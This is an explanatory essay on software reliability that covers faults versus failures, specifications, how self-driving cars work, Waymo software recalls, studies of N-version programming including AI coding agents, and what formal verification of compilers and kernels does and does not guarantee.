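# Can software be more reliable than the people who write it? Specification, rare situations and self-driving cars

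## Faults, failures and specifications, and how a self-driving car is built

Software reliability is the branch of engineering that studies how often programs fail in use, why they fail, and how much engineers can know about failures in advance. Its classic subjects are aircraft controls and the shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. Self-driving cars are a newer subject. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities.

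People make mistakes when they write software, yet some programs do a narrow job more reliably than any person. The explanation has five claims, from the removal of mistakes before use to the proof of reliability before anyone depends on the result. It uses ordinary words in strict senses, which can be illustrated with a small program that controls the barrier where a road crosses a railway.

The railway has a northbound and a southbound track, each with an approach sensor 1,200 metres before the road and an exit sensor just beyond it. When a train passes an approach sensor, the program switches on the warning lights, waits 15 seconds for the road to clear and then lowers the barrier, which takes another 10 seconds. The fastest trains on the line travel at 30 metres a second and take 40 seconds to reach the road, so the barrier is down 15 seconds before they arrive. The program raises the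 barrier after the train has passed the exit sensor.

### Faults and failures

Suppose the programmer used a single yes-or-no value to record whether a train is near. An approach sensor sets the value to "yes", an exit sensor sets it to "no", and the barrier rises when the value becomes "no". This works with one train at a time. But if a northbound and a southbound train arrive together, both set the value to "yes". When the northbound train leaves, it sets the value to "no", and the barrier rises while the southbound train is still coming. The programmer should have kept a count of the trains nearby instead of a yes-or-no value.

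The single value is a fault, a mistake that is in the program from the day someone writes it, even if it never does harm. The barrier rising in front of a train is a failure, an occasion when the system does not do what people required of it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), places a third term, error, between the two. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, such as a stored "no" while a train is near. A fault is dormant until some input produces an error, and an error can disappear harmlessly if the program overwrites the wrong value before using it.

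Avižienis and colleagues count deliberate decisions as faults, as well as slips. These decisions are often trade-offs to save money or preserve performance, and the developers recognise them as faults only after something has gone wrong. The barrier's programmer may have thought of the case with two trains and judged it too rare to handle.

### Why a program has a failure rate

The motor that lifts the barrier will eventually wear out. Two identical motors installed on the same morning will break at different times, and engineers call this kind of failure random. The single yes-or-no value causes a systematic failure, in which the barrier rises again whenever exactly the same conditions recur.

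The difference affects what works as a backup. A spare motor helps because the two motors are unlikely to break together, but a spare computer running the same program doesn't, since both computers will raise the barrier at the same moment. Avižienis and colleagues explain that for repeatable design faults, the backup has to be a separately designed program.

A deterministic program gives the same output every time it gets the same input, so an input that triggers a failure will always trigger it. The failures still have to be described with probabilities, because nobody knows when that input will next arrive. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the usual terminology very misleading because it suggests that probability doesn't apply. If delays and timetables bring two trains to the crossing together on one day in a hundred, on average, the program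 fails about once in a hundred days, and the railway needs the same kind of probability figure for it as for the motor.

The program might fail every afternoon on a busy main line but never on a branch line with one track and one train. Its reliability therefore depends on where it is used, and is defined as the probability that it works without failure for a stated time, distance or number of uses under stated conditions. Littlewood notes that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers could not use test results from one environment to predict reliability in a different one.

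Engineers state the reliability of a system that acts only when called on as a probability of failure per demand. The requirement for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was one failure in a thousand demands. For a system that runs continuously, they use a rate, such as one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft flight control.

Faults also differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Littlewood cites records from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program can contain many such faults and still rarely fail.

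### Correct, reliable, safe

A program is correct if it meets its specification for every possible input. A program is therefore either correct or incorrect, and the barrier program with the single value is incorrect wherever it runs, even on the branch line, where its reliability is perfect.

Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings. A level-crossing barrier that jams in the lowered position is failing, but it still keeps drivers off the rails. If a barrier works for 99,999 trains and stays up for the next one, it is very reliable, but someone may be killed.

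Car standards define safety as a matter of degree, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains. ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without anything breaking, because the specification left something out or the technology has reached its limits.

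### Requirements and specifications

The requirement, meaning what people want from the crossing, is that no road vehicle is on the rails when a train passes. The program cannot meet it directly because it has no sensor for cars and no control over drivers.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through the same difficulty with a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that nobody enter without paying, but the computer gets no signal when a visitor enters. It gets one signal when someone inserts a coin and another when someone pushes the bar, and it can lock or unlock the turnstile. A specification may mention only events at the boundary between machine and world, may constrain only what the machine controls, and may not depend on the future.

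The specification for the crossing might be to switch on the lights when an approach sensor sends a signal, start lowering the barrier 15 seconds later, and keep it down until there have been as many exit signals as approach signals. It no longer mentions cars or drivers.

Three facts about the world connect this specification to the requirement: every train triggers the sensors, drivers stop at a closed barrier, and no train goes faster than 30 metres a second. If the railway buys trains that travel at 50 metres a second, they cover the 1,200 metres in 24 seconds. The barrier needs 25 seconds, so a train reaches the road before the barrier is fully down. The program has met its specification exactly, but this is still a failure as Avižienis and colleagues define it, because they measure failure against what the system is for. The fault is in the specification, and people may discover it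 only from the consequences.

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives a less dramatic example. A password-operated door lock works well in an office, where staff keep their passwords to themselves, but is useless in a care home where residents share theirs because they cannot remember them.

Engineers distinguish between verification and validation. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, and it would expose the single yes-or-no value. Validation is checking that a system which meets its specification does what people need, and it would have to uncover the faster trains. Easterbrook also includes in verification a check, made by reasoning alone, that the specification brings about the requirement if the assumed facts hold. Validation then covers only whether the developers have found all the relevant requirements and facts. He writes that with a precise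 enough specification, checking the program against it is entirely objective and a computer might even do it.

### From sensors to steering

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task, with no human driver, within stated limits. The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which discourages the word "self-driving" as imprecise. The driving task covers steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights and horn, but not choosing the destination.

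As such a car approaches the level crossing and the warning lights begin to flash, its cameras detect the colour of the lights. Its radar measures the distance and speed of the lorry ahead from radio echoes, and its lidar uses reflected laser pulses in a similar way to produce a three-dimensional outline of the scene. Driverless taxis commonly carry all three kinds of sensor, though some developers rely mainly on cameras. Many systems also use a detailed map, made beforehand, that marks the lanes, the stop line and the crossing. The software works out where the car is by matching sensor readings to this map.

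The car's sensors give it an incomplete view. They have a limited range, some radar pulses return no echo, and a parked van hides whatever is behind it. Koopman and Widen point out that the software has to build its model of the world from partial and noisy information.

The next step is recognition, in which the software groups the raw readings into objects, labels them (lorry, cyclist, barrier, red light) and tracks each from moment to moment. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that got this wrong behind a long articulated bus. Its software detected both halves of the bus but tracked the front half and ignored the back half, which the car then hit.

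The next stage is prediction, in which the software estimates where each moving object could be over the next few seconds and how likely each path is. The lorry will probably stop at the line. The cyclist may wait behind it or ride up alongside.

Then the software compares possible paths and speeds for the car itself, based on the risk of collision, the traffic rules and the comfort of the passengers. Here it selects a path in which the car brakes gently and stops behind the lorry, clear of the rails. Control software turns the chosen path into commands to the steering, motor and brakes, and corrects them as the car drifts from the path. The whole cycle repeats many times a second.

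Developers can build any of these stages by writing rules by hand or by training a neural network, which means collecting many examples and running a procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs are close to the right answers. Recognition is now almost always learned, because nobody has managed to write rules that pick out a cyclist in every posture and light. Prediction is usually learned too, from recordings of how road users moved. The choice of path often combines the two methods, with a trained network proposing or ranking paths and hand-written code rejecting any that break a fixed limit. Control is still largely hand-written, using formulas from older control engineering. The division varies between companies, and some train one large network to turn camera images directly into a path.

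Cars in service normally run a fixed version of all this until the company sends out another. A gap in the training examples is therefore a fault in the same sense as the barrier's single value. Every car with that version has the fault, which stays dormant until an input triggers it.

### Levels, limits and help from outside

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, of which Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, while a human driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within stated limits, including bringing the car to a safe stop, and nobody on board has to be ready to help. The levels define the roles of the human and the system, so a Level 2 driver who stops paying attention is still the driver.

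The stated limits are the operating domain (in the standard, "operational design domain"): the roads, places, weather, speeds and times for which the developer designed the system. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. A pilot is supposed to keep an aircraft out of extreme weather, but Koopman and Widen observe that in a car with no driver, the duty to stay within the limits falls by default to the system, including when conditions change halfway through a trip.

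When the software cannot resolve a situation by itself, a person elsewhere can answer a query from the software or suggest a route while the car continues to do the driving. This is called remote assistance. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that appears too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. In remote driving, by contrast, a person elsewhere works the steering and brakes in real time, and SAE International does not count this as automation.

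If the car cannot continue the trip, it makes a fallback stop, which the standard calls a "minimal risk condition". Depending on what has gone wrong, it may pull off the road or halt in its lane, using backup power if the main supply has failed. Some risk remains, since a car that stops to avoid a crash can still block an ambulance.

### What a recall means

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and remedy it, a process called a recall. Recalling an ordinary car often means a trip to the dealer for a new part, but the defective component in a driverless taxi is usually the software, which the company can replace over the air.

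NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that would stop for a school bus and then, in certain circumstances, set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo owned all the cars involved, and all of them already had the new software when the company filed the report.

A recall can begin before the permanent fix is ready. In May 2026 NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 Waymo driving systems whose software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car had encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road on April 20, and the company changed its operations that day. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle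 drove into a flooded road* (2026) describes the interim measures as tighter weather limits and updated maps, so Waymo narrowed the operating domain while its engineers worked on the software. Electrek (2026) reported that the cars would receive the eventual fix much as a phone receives an update.

In June NHTSA (2026) acknowledged another recall, of 3,871 systems that might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway. These systems are all copies of the same software, whereas a recall for a worn or badly made part would cover the cars from a bad batch.

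## How a program can be more reliable than the people who write it

Programmers make mistakes, and so do the colleagues who review and test their code. Their tools are also programs written by fallible people. A finished program contains many human decisions, some of them wrong, so it is hard to see how it could be more reliable than its makers, and it could easily be less reliable. A driver who misjudges a gap in the traffic makes the mistake once and may see it in time to brake, but if a programmer misjudges how a car should treat gaps, every car that runs the program repeats the mistake until somebody changes the code.

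Most of this is true. The case for software therefore has to explain how fallible people can make something less fallible than themselves, and it needs five claims:

1. People can remove the mistakes they made in writing a program before anyone uses it, and running the program adds no lapses of attention.
2. A program that meets its specification does what people want.
3. People can specify the situations that the program will meet.
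4. The situations they leave out are too rare to matter.
5. Engineers can show that the program is reliable before people depend on it.

All five are achievable for the level-crossing barrier because its program handles only four sensors and trains stay on their rails. The last three are much harder to achieve in driving. This section covers the first claim, which is the direct target of the objection.

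The program doesn't have to be perfect for the argument to hold. In *Driving at Perfection*, Smith disputed a reported remark by someone close to Google's self-driving car project that the car "always does the right thing". He replied that systems fail and that it would be better to ask whether computers drive better than people. By his rough estimate, American drivers in 2009 crashed one vehicle for every 160,000 miles, which is a fairly high standard for a computer to beat.

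### Mistakes in writing and failures in use

How often a programmer makes mistakes is different from how often the finished program fails, and a good deal of work happens between the mistakes and the finished program. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported figures for both. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote their own version of the same program, which reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

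The students spent an average of 5 hours reading the specification, 16 hours designing and writing the program, and 27 hours testing and correcting it. In the trials that followed, each program needed a second or two of computer time per decision. A driver turning across traffic has about as long to decide, but cannot test the decision and correct it before making the turn.

After all that testing, 21 of the students' 27 programs still contained at least one fault. There were 45 faults altogether in programs averaging 554 lines, or about three per thousand lines, which is not especially good. Yet when Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million randomly generated cases, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Half of the 21 students who had guessed their own program's reliability had put it at 95% or lower.

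Even an elementary mistake could have no effect on most inputs. One student typed the wrong letter in a list of coordinates, so the program used the height of one radar echo in place of another's. This mistake caused 1,297 failures in the million cases.

### A machine that does what we order

The idea that a machine can do only what it is instructed to do is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints the note in which she warned against exaggerating the machine's powers: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She was denying that the machine could originate anything, but her claim can also seem to imply that a machine can do nothing better than we can.

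A programmer can write every instruction in a program and still not know what the program will do. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been hasty in working out what they would do. He thought that people who ruled out such surprises wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had put a small program on the computer at Manchester that returned a sixteen-figure number for any sixteen-figure number it was given, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones.

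The consequences of a program that nobody foresaw can make it less reliable or more reliable. A barrier may rise in front of a second train, but a program may also perform better than its programmer could. There was a good example of such performance by the end of the 1950s.

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program that played checkers (draughts). The program looked several moves ahead, scored each position it might reach, and chose its move assuming that the opponent would always make the best reply. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as how freely the pieces could move.

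Samuel supplied the rules, the aim of gaining pieces, and a list of 38 other features that might matter. He did not supply the weights or say whether each feature was good or bad. The program worked these out by playing against a second version of itself. After each move, it compared its earlier score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights if the two differed enough. Samuel reported that eight or ten hours of play could make such a program better at draughts than the person who wrote it.

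The program did not become a master. After one series of 28 games, Samuel rated it a better-than-average player with weak openings, and it still could not win a certain ending with two kings against one. But it could outplay Samuel while it still contained one of his mistakes. When the learning version beat its opponent often enough, the opponent was supposed to take over its weights, but a programming error disabled this step in part of a later series.

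Samuel did not think he had refuted Lovelace. A year later he wrote in the journal *Science*, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the odd malfunction. The two positions are compatible because Samuel gave the program its aim but not its skill, which he lacked himself. He pointed out that if he had given the piece count the wrong sign, the program would have become steadily better at losing its pieces. Lovelace's remark is a good reason to worry about whether people have given a machine the right instructions, but it doesn't limit how well the machine can carry them out.

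### What running a program adds

Turing also distinguished two kinds of machine mistake. In an error of functioning, a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from its design. In an error of conclusion, the machine works as designed but gives a wrong answer. When the barrier rises too early because of the single yes-or-no value, that is an error of conclusion.

People make both kinds. A keeper who lowers the barrier by hand might forget only once in 10,000 trains, which would be a good record for a dull job. With 100 trains a day, the barrier would still be up for three or four trains a year, even though the keeper knows the rule perfectly. Better rules won't help, and training helps only a little. Whoever wrote the program only had to remember once to include the instruction to lower the barrier.

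The computer running the program can still break down, but a spare can take over, so this half of the first claim holds.

This reliability does not rule out errors of conclusion, in which a machine works as designed but gives a wrong answer. Turing's example was a method that draws general conclusions from particular cases, which must sometimes go wrong. A network trained on pictures to recognise cyclists works in this way. Self-driving software doesn't get drowsy or look at a phone, but it can still overlook the back half of an articulated bus.

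### Four checks

People can also find and remove their mistakes before anyone uses the program. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes how one experimental program changed as its programmers repaired it five times. The first version gave wrong answers to 98% of inputs, and the sixth to about one in 1,300. The failure rate fell more than 1,000-fold without a comparable change in how careful the programmers were. The first two repairs cut the rate almost 400-fold, and the next three cut it by a further factor of about three.

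Repeated checking can remove almost all of a program's faults, provided the checks don't tend to miss the same ones. Suppose a large program contains 1,000 faults and goes through four checks: the programmer's own tests, a colleague's review, an automatic search for suspicious code and a trial in simulation. Used alone, each check would miss 20% of the faults. If the checks are independent, meaning that a fault that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next, then on average 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.6 faults remain after all four.

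Now suppose that none of the four checks can detect 50 of the 1,000 faults, perhaps because everyone has misunderstood the same sentence of the specification. Each check used alone would still miss 200 faults, but 50 of these are now the same for every check, and only the other 150 are a matter of chance.

| Checks completed | Faults left if the checks are independent | Faults left if all checks share a 5% blind spot |
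|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 74 |
| 3 | 8 | 54 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 51 |

The two cases are indistinguishable after the first check, but after the fourth, one program has about 30 times as many faults as the other. A fifth check with the same blind spot would remove less than one more fault, while one that was no better overall but missed a different 20% would remove about 40.

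Many of the remaining faults may almost never cause a failure. But by this calculation, the first claim depends on whether people make the same mistakes when they work separately.

### Whether separate programmers make separate mistakes

Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to answer this question. They tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions together and uses the majority answer. This is one way to follow the advice of Avižienis and colleagues to guard against design faults with a separately designed backup program.

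In theory, the method is extremely effective. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. A system that runs once a second would then have roughly a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. Engineers can defend the assumption of independence for hardware because the spare parts have separate boxes and power supplies. Mistakes in programs come from human reasoning, which engineers can't physically isolate in this way.

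The 27 students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 test cases. The set was different for each program so that this test would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then compared each program's output in the million main cases with that of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

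Two or more programs failed in 1,255 of the cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives about 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. In two of the cases, eight programs failed. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault occurred at both universities.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but these programs compared numbers only to a limited precision, so the methods disagreed in borderline cases. Other students, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, checked for an angle of zero at one of the points and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line.

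One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes there whoever they are. Another is that everybody also makes plenty of individual slips, but compilers and tests catch most of those and leave the common misconceptions, as in the right-hand column of the table.

The criticism was fierce and came mostly from Avižienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and his former students. They said the programs were casual classroom work, that 200 tests were far too few, that the task was too small to allow variety, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also had a rival result from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where six teams had each written a flight-control program in a different language. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair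 was identical.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs were at least as reliable as any for which the critics had published failure rates. The students had done their own testing, and the 200 cases were only a condition of entry to the experiment. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long, against six for theirs, because it laid down many of the algorithms, which left the teams less freedom to differ. Most importantly, the UCLA group had counted identical faults and had not measured how often the versions failed together, which can happen even when their faults are different. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later measured this, using 20 programs from four universities and a process close to the UCLA one, and also found that the failures were not independent.

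This reply is convincing on the statistical point. It does not show that better methods would make no difference, and the two authors say only that nobody had done the experiment. They also did not conclude that voting is useless. In their data, a single program failed on average in about 700 cases per million, and a vote among three failed in about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed in about one. Voting therefore removed well over nine-tenths of the failures, but it still failed about 40 times as often as the theory predicted.

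The same problem affects testers. The reply cites a study by Shimeall and Leveson of eight versions of another program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. People who overlook a case when writing a program may well overlook it again when choosing tests.

### AI models as programmers and checkers

AI models can now write programs and look for faults in them. A model would be most useful as a checker if it caught faults that people miss, like the fifth check that removes 40 faults. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) provides some evidence on whether models do this. The researchers gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code by itself. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting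 programs passed the 200 entry tests.

In the million main cases, 27 of the 48 AI programs never failed. That is a better record than the students', although Shape of Code notes that later groups of human programmers also made far fewer errors than the 1986 students. But at least two of the AI programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs written by agents from different companies, in different languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs.

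The most common fault was again in the geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and took majority votes. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million cases to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. They conclude that voting among AI-written programs is worthwhile. One very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all the failures by single programs, and the other two members of a group could outvote it. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, with a maximum of 419, so voting did little to correct the fault that many programs shared.

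A smaller set of failures arose where the specification is ambiguous about how to compare angles at limited precision. Knight and Leveson had corrected the specification after an earlier experiment and believed that none of their shared faults came from ambiguity in it. A team of AI reviewers could therefore have the same weakness as a team of human reviewers. The agents in this study wrote programs rather than reviewing them, so the evidence is only indirect, but it is a reason not to count five models as five independent checks. For some programs, mathematical proof offers a different kind of check that covers every possible input.

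### One fault in every copy

Checking continues after a program goes into service, and a single repair can correct every copy. Waymo's repair for the school-bus fault went to every car in the recall, whereas a driver who learns something from a near miss is the only one who learns it. A repair also stays in place unless someone undoes it, so a car that joins the fleet next year will have it from the first day.

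Rare faults also show up sooner in a large fleet. One of Littlewood's 5,000-year faults would probably never appear in a single machine, but it will cause about one failure a year among 5,000 machines that run all the time. Engineers can then repair it in every machine, though in a car that first failure may injure a passenger or a pedestrian.

The drawback of identical copies is that they share every remaining fault, as the Waymo recalls showed, and a bad repair spreads as quickly as a good one. Human drivers have different weaknesses, so when a road floods or a traffic light goes dead, some make mistakes while others cope. Cars with the same software are likely to fail together, and if a storm or a power cut puts many of them in the same situation at once, a whole fleet can come to a stop.

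## What mathematical proof guarantees, and errors in the specification

Testers can run the barrier program on ten thousand random timetables and still try only a few of its possible inputs. A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification can cover every input, just as a proof about triangles covers triangles that nobody has drawn. Engineers call this method formal verification. It can expose a fault that the programmer, the reviewer and the tester all missed, provided the fault is a departure from the specification.

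The second claim is that a program that meets its specification does what people want. Programs with proofs are a good test of this claim, because any failure must come from something the proof doesn't cover.

### A proof about a sorting routine

A routine that sorts lists of numbers has too many possible inputs to test them all. There are 10^30 different lists of ten whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 30 trillion years to test them all. The routine's specification is that, for every input, each number in the output is no larger than the next.

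The routine takes the input numbers one at a time and inserts each into the output just before the first larger number, or at the end if there isn't one. The proof that it meets the specification has three steps:

1. An empty list is in order.
2. If a list is in order, it is still in order after an insertion, because every number before the new one is no larger and every number after it is larger.
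3. The output starts empty and changes only by insertions, so it is in order however long the input is.

In a machine-checked proof, people write each step in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Coq or Lean, checks that the step follows from earlier ones. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical, and only a fairly small part of the proof assistant has to be correct for the check to be reliable.

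However, a routine that always returns an empty list also meets the specification, and a proof assistant will accept a proof that it does. Whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The obvious fix, requiring every number in the input to appear in the output and vice versa, would still allow a routine to turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification has to require that each number appear exactly as many times in the output as in the input.

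The insertion routine does keep every number, but the original proof does not guarantee this. Even the corrected specification may not be enough. An airline that sorts its waiting list by fare class may want passengers in the same class to stay in the order in which they booked, and a routine can meet the corrected specification while changing that order.

### Compilers and an operating-system kernel

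A compiler translates programs written in languages such as C into instructions for the processor. A fault in the compiler can turn a correct barrier program into an incorrect one. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues built CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the original should. A C compiler is well suited to proof because C has a written standard that already describes fairly exactly what each program should do.

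Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers translated each program with several compilers and compared the results of running the translations. They assumed that a compiler was wrong if its translation gave a different result from the majority. Over three years they reported more than 325 faults. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and translated another one wrongly without any warning. One release of Ubuntu Linux came with a version of GCC, a popular free compiler, that mistranslated a test of whether 1 is greater than 255, so the test came out true.

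CompCert failed too, but in different places. Six of its wrong translations came from the front end, the part that reads the C text, which the proof did not cover. Two more problems came from the mathematical model of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of numbers in one kind of instruction. Another tool in the chain caught those two before they did any harm. Leroy then extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues tested the new version for six years of processor time and found no wrong translations, which was true of none of the other ten compilers. Their random programs contained no strings or floating-point arithmetic, so they did not cover all of C, but the same tests had found faults in the central stages of all the other compilers.

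The study also bears on whether separate programmers make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson found that they did, but the researchers in this study never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They suggest that this is because most compiler faults are in stages that work on an internal form of the program, which differs greatly between compilers. Programs may therefore fail independently if their designs differ enough, though comparing outputs cannot reveal a mistake that every compiler shares.

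The kernel of an operating system is the part with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, described what they believed to be the first complete proof for a general-purpose kernel. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, of which Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 7,500 as verified. The proof is 200,000 lines long.

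Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into methods and tools that later projects could reuse. Before the team began to prove the C code in earnest, several student projects and early work on a version for another type of processor had exposed 16 defects. The proof exposed another 144. Most were typing mistakes, misreadings of the detailed design, and places that the programmers had forgotten to update.

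According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a departure from the specification in the verified code since 2009. A valid proof more or less guarantees this, so the kernel's unverified code is more informative. Over the same period, the developers found defects in every class of that code. Some of it may be harder to get right because it starts the machine or controls hardware directly, but comparing code within the same kernel is still a closer comparison than most.

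Klein and colleagues anticipated the objection that the proof only shows that the program has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They agreed, but answered that the specification is a third the length of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can examine it more easily. The project also runs tests on the verified code to check that the specification is what the developers intended.

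One feature added later changed less than 5% of the kernel's code but required about a person-year of extra proof work, because it broke properties that many other parts of the proof relied on. Extra work like this would be a serious obstacle for a company that revises its cars' software several times a year.

### The Space Shuttle's software

Engineers can also produce software with very few faults without proof. The Space Shuttle's main flight software had about 420,000 lines, nearly 50 times as many as seL4, and its maintainers relied mainly on inspection, testing and careful records. Charles Fishman (1996), in *They Write the Right Stuff*, reported that the last three versions had one known error each, and the last eleven had 17 in total. When the maintainers found an error, they corrected it, looked for the weakness in their working methods that had let it through, and searched for other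 errors that might have got in the same way.

This took 260 people and $35 million a year, and a large part of the work was specification. A change to let the Shuttle navigate by satellite affected 6,366 lines of code, and its specification was 2,500 pages.

The count covers only errors that somebody found, and the early years went less smoothly. In April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned first launch, the separately written backup program failed to synchronise with the main one, and NASA postponed the flight for two days. John Garman, a NASA software engineer, later explained in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* that a small timing fault had a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time the computers started up. Both programs could fly the Shuttle, but the fault came from an assumption about how they fitted together.

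### Faults in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for assumptions like that in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which exchange messages under strict rules called protocols, so that the service keeps working if one computer crashes or a message arrives late. Such protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly, but none of the 16 faults the researchers found were in the protocols.

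| Where the fault lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | The code assumed that a request always arrives in one piece, and part of a request crashed the server |
| Specifications | 2 | One check tested the wrong variable, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving program crashed, the tool reported that the proof had succeeded |
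| Verified protocols | 0 | None turned up in more than eight months of searching |

The other specification fault resembles the omission in the sorting example. A system of this kind should carry out each request only once, even if the network delivers it twice. Otherwise, a bank could make the same payment twice. One of the three systems discarded duplicates, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this feature off, and the altered program still passed verification. The system's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include the feature.

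The researchers point to the many known protocol faults in mature systems without proofs and conclude that verification works. Jones (2017) objected to this comparison on a system-safety mailing list, in a thread titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. He wanted to know which method produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The study doesn't answer this question, which is a fair one because seL4's proof took about nine times as much work as the kernel. It is still informative that the faults were in the connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools, because these amounted to only a few hundred lines in a typical system.

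In a more recent case, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, an encryption library from the company Cryspen. Two were in the mathematical specification, and one was in a proof that the documentation described as complete. The two companies were already in a public dispute, and Cryspen had written that no bugs had been found in the verified code, so this is one side's account. Still, a published encryption standard is about as exact as a written requirement can be, and people can make mistakes even when they translate one into a formal language.

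### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that no proof can guarantee what a computer will do. He distinguished between a program as a set of instructions for an imaginary machine, which by definition behaves exactly as its designers stipulate, and a program as a set of instructions that causes a physical machine to act. We can prove what the imaginary machine will do, but the proof applies to the physical machine only if its circuits behave the same way, and only observation can support that assumption.

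Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, signed a letter that called Fetzer's article irresponsible and accused him of attacking a parody of their field. In a more useful reply, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young pointed out that many layers separate a program from the physics of a chip, and that engineers can describe most of them mathematically. A proof can therefore extend down through the compiler and the processor's design to its logic gates, leaving only the assumption that the gates work.

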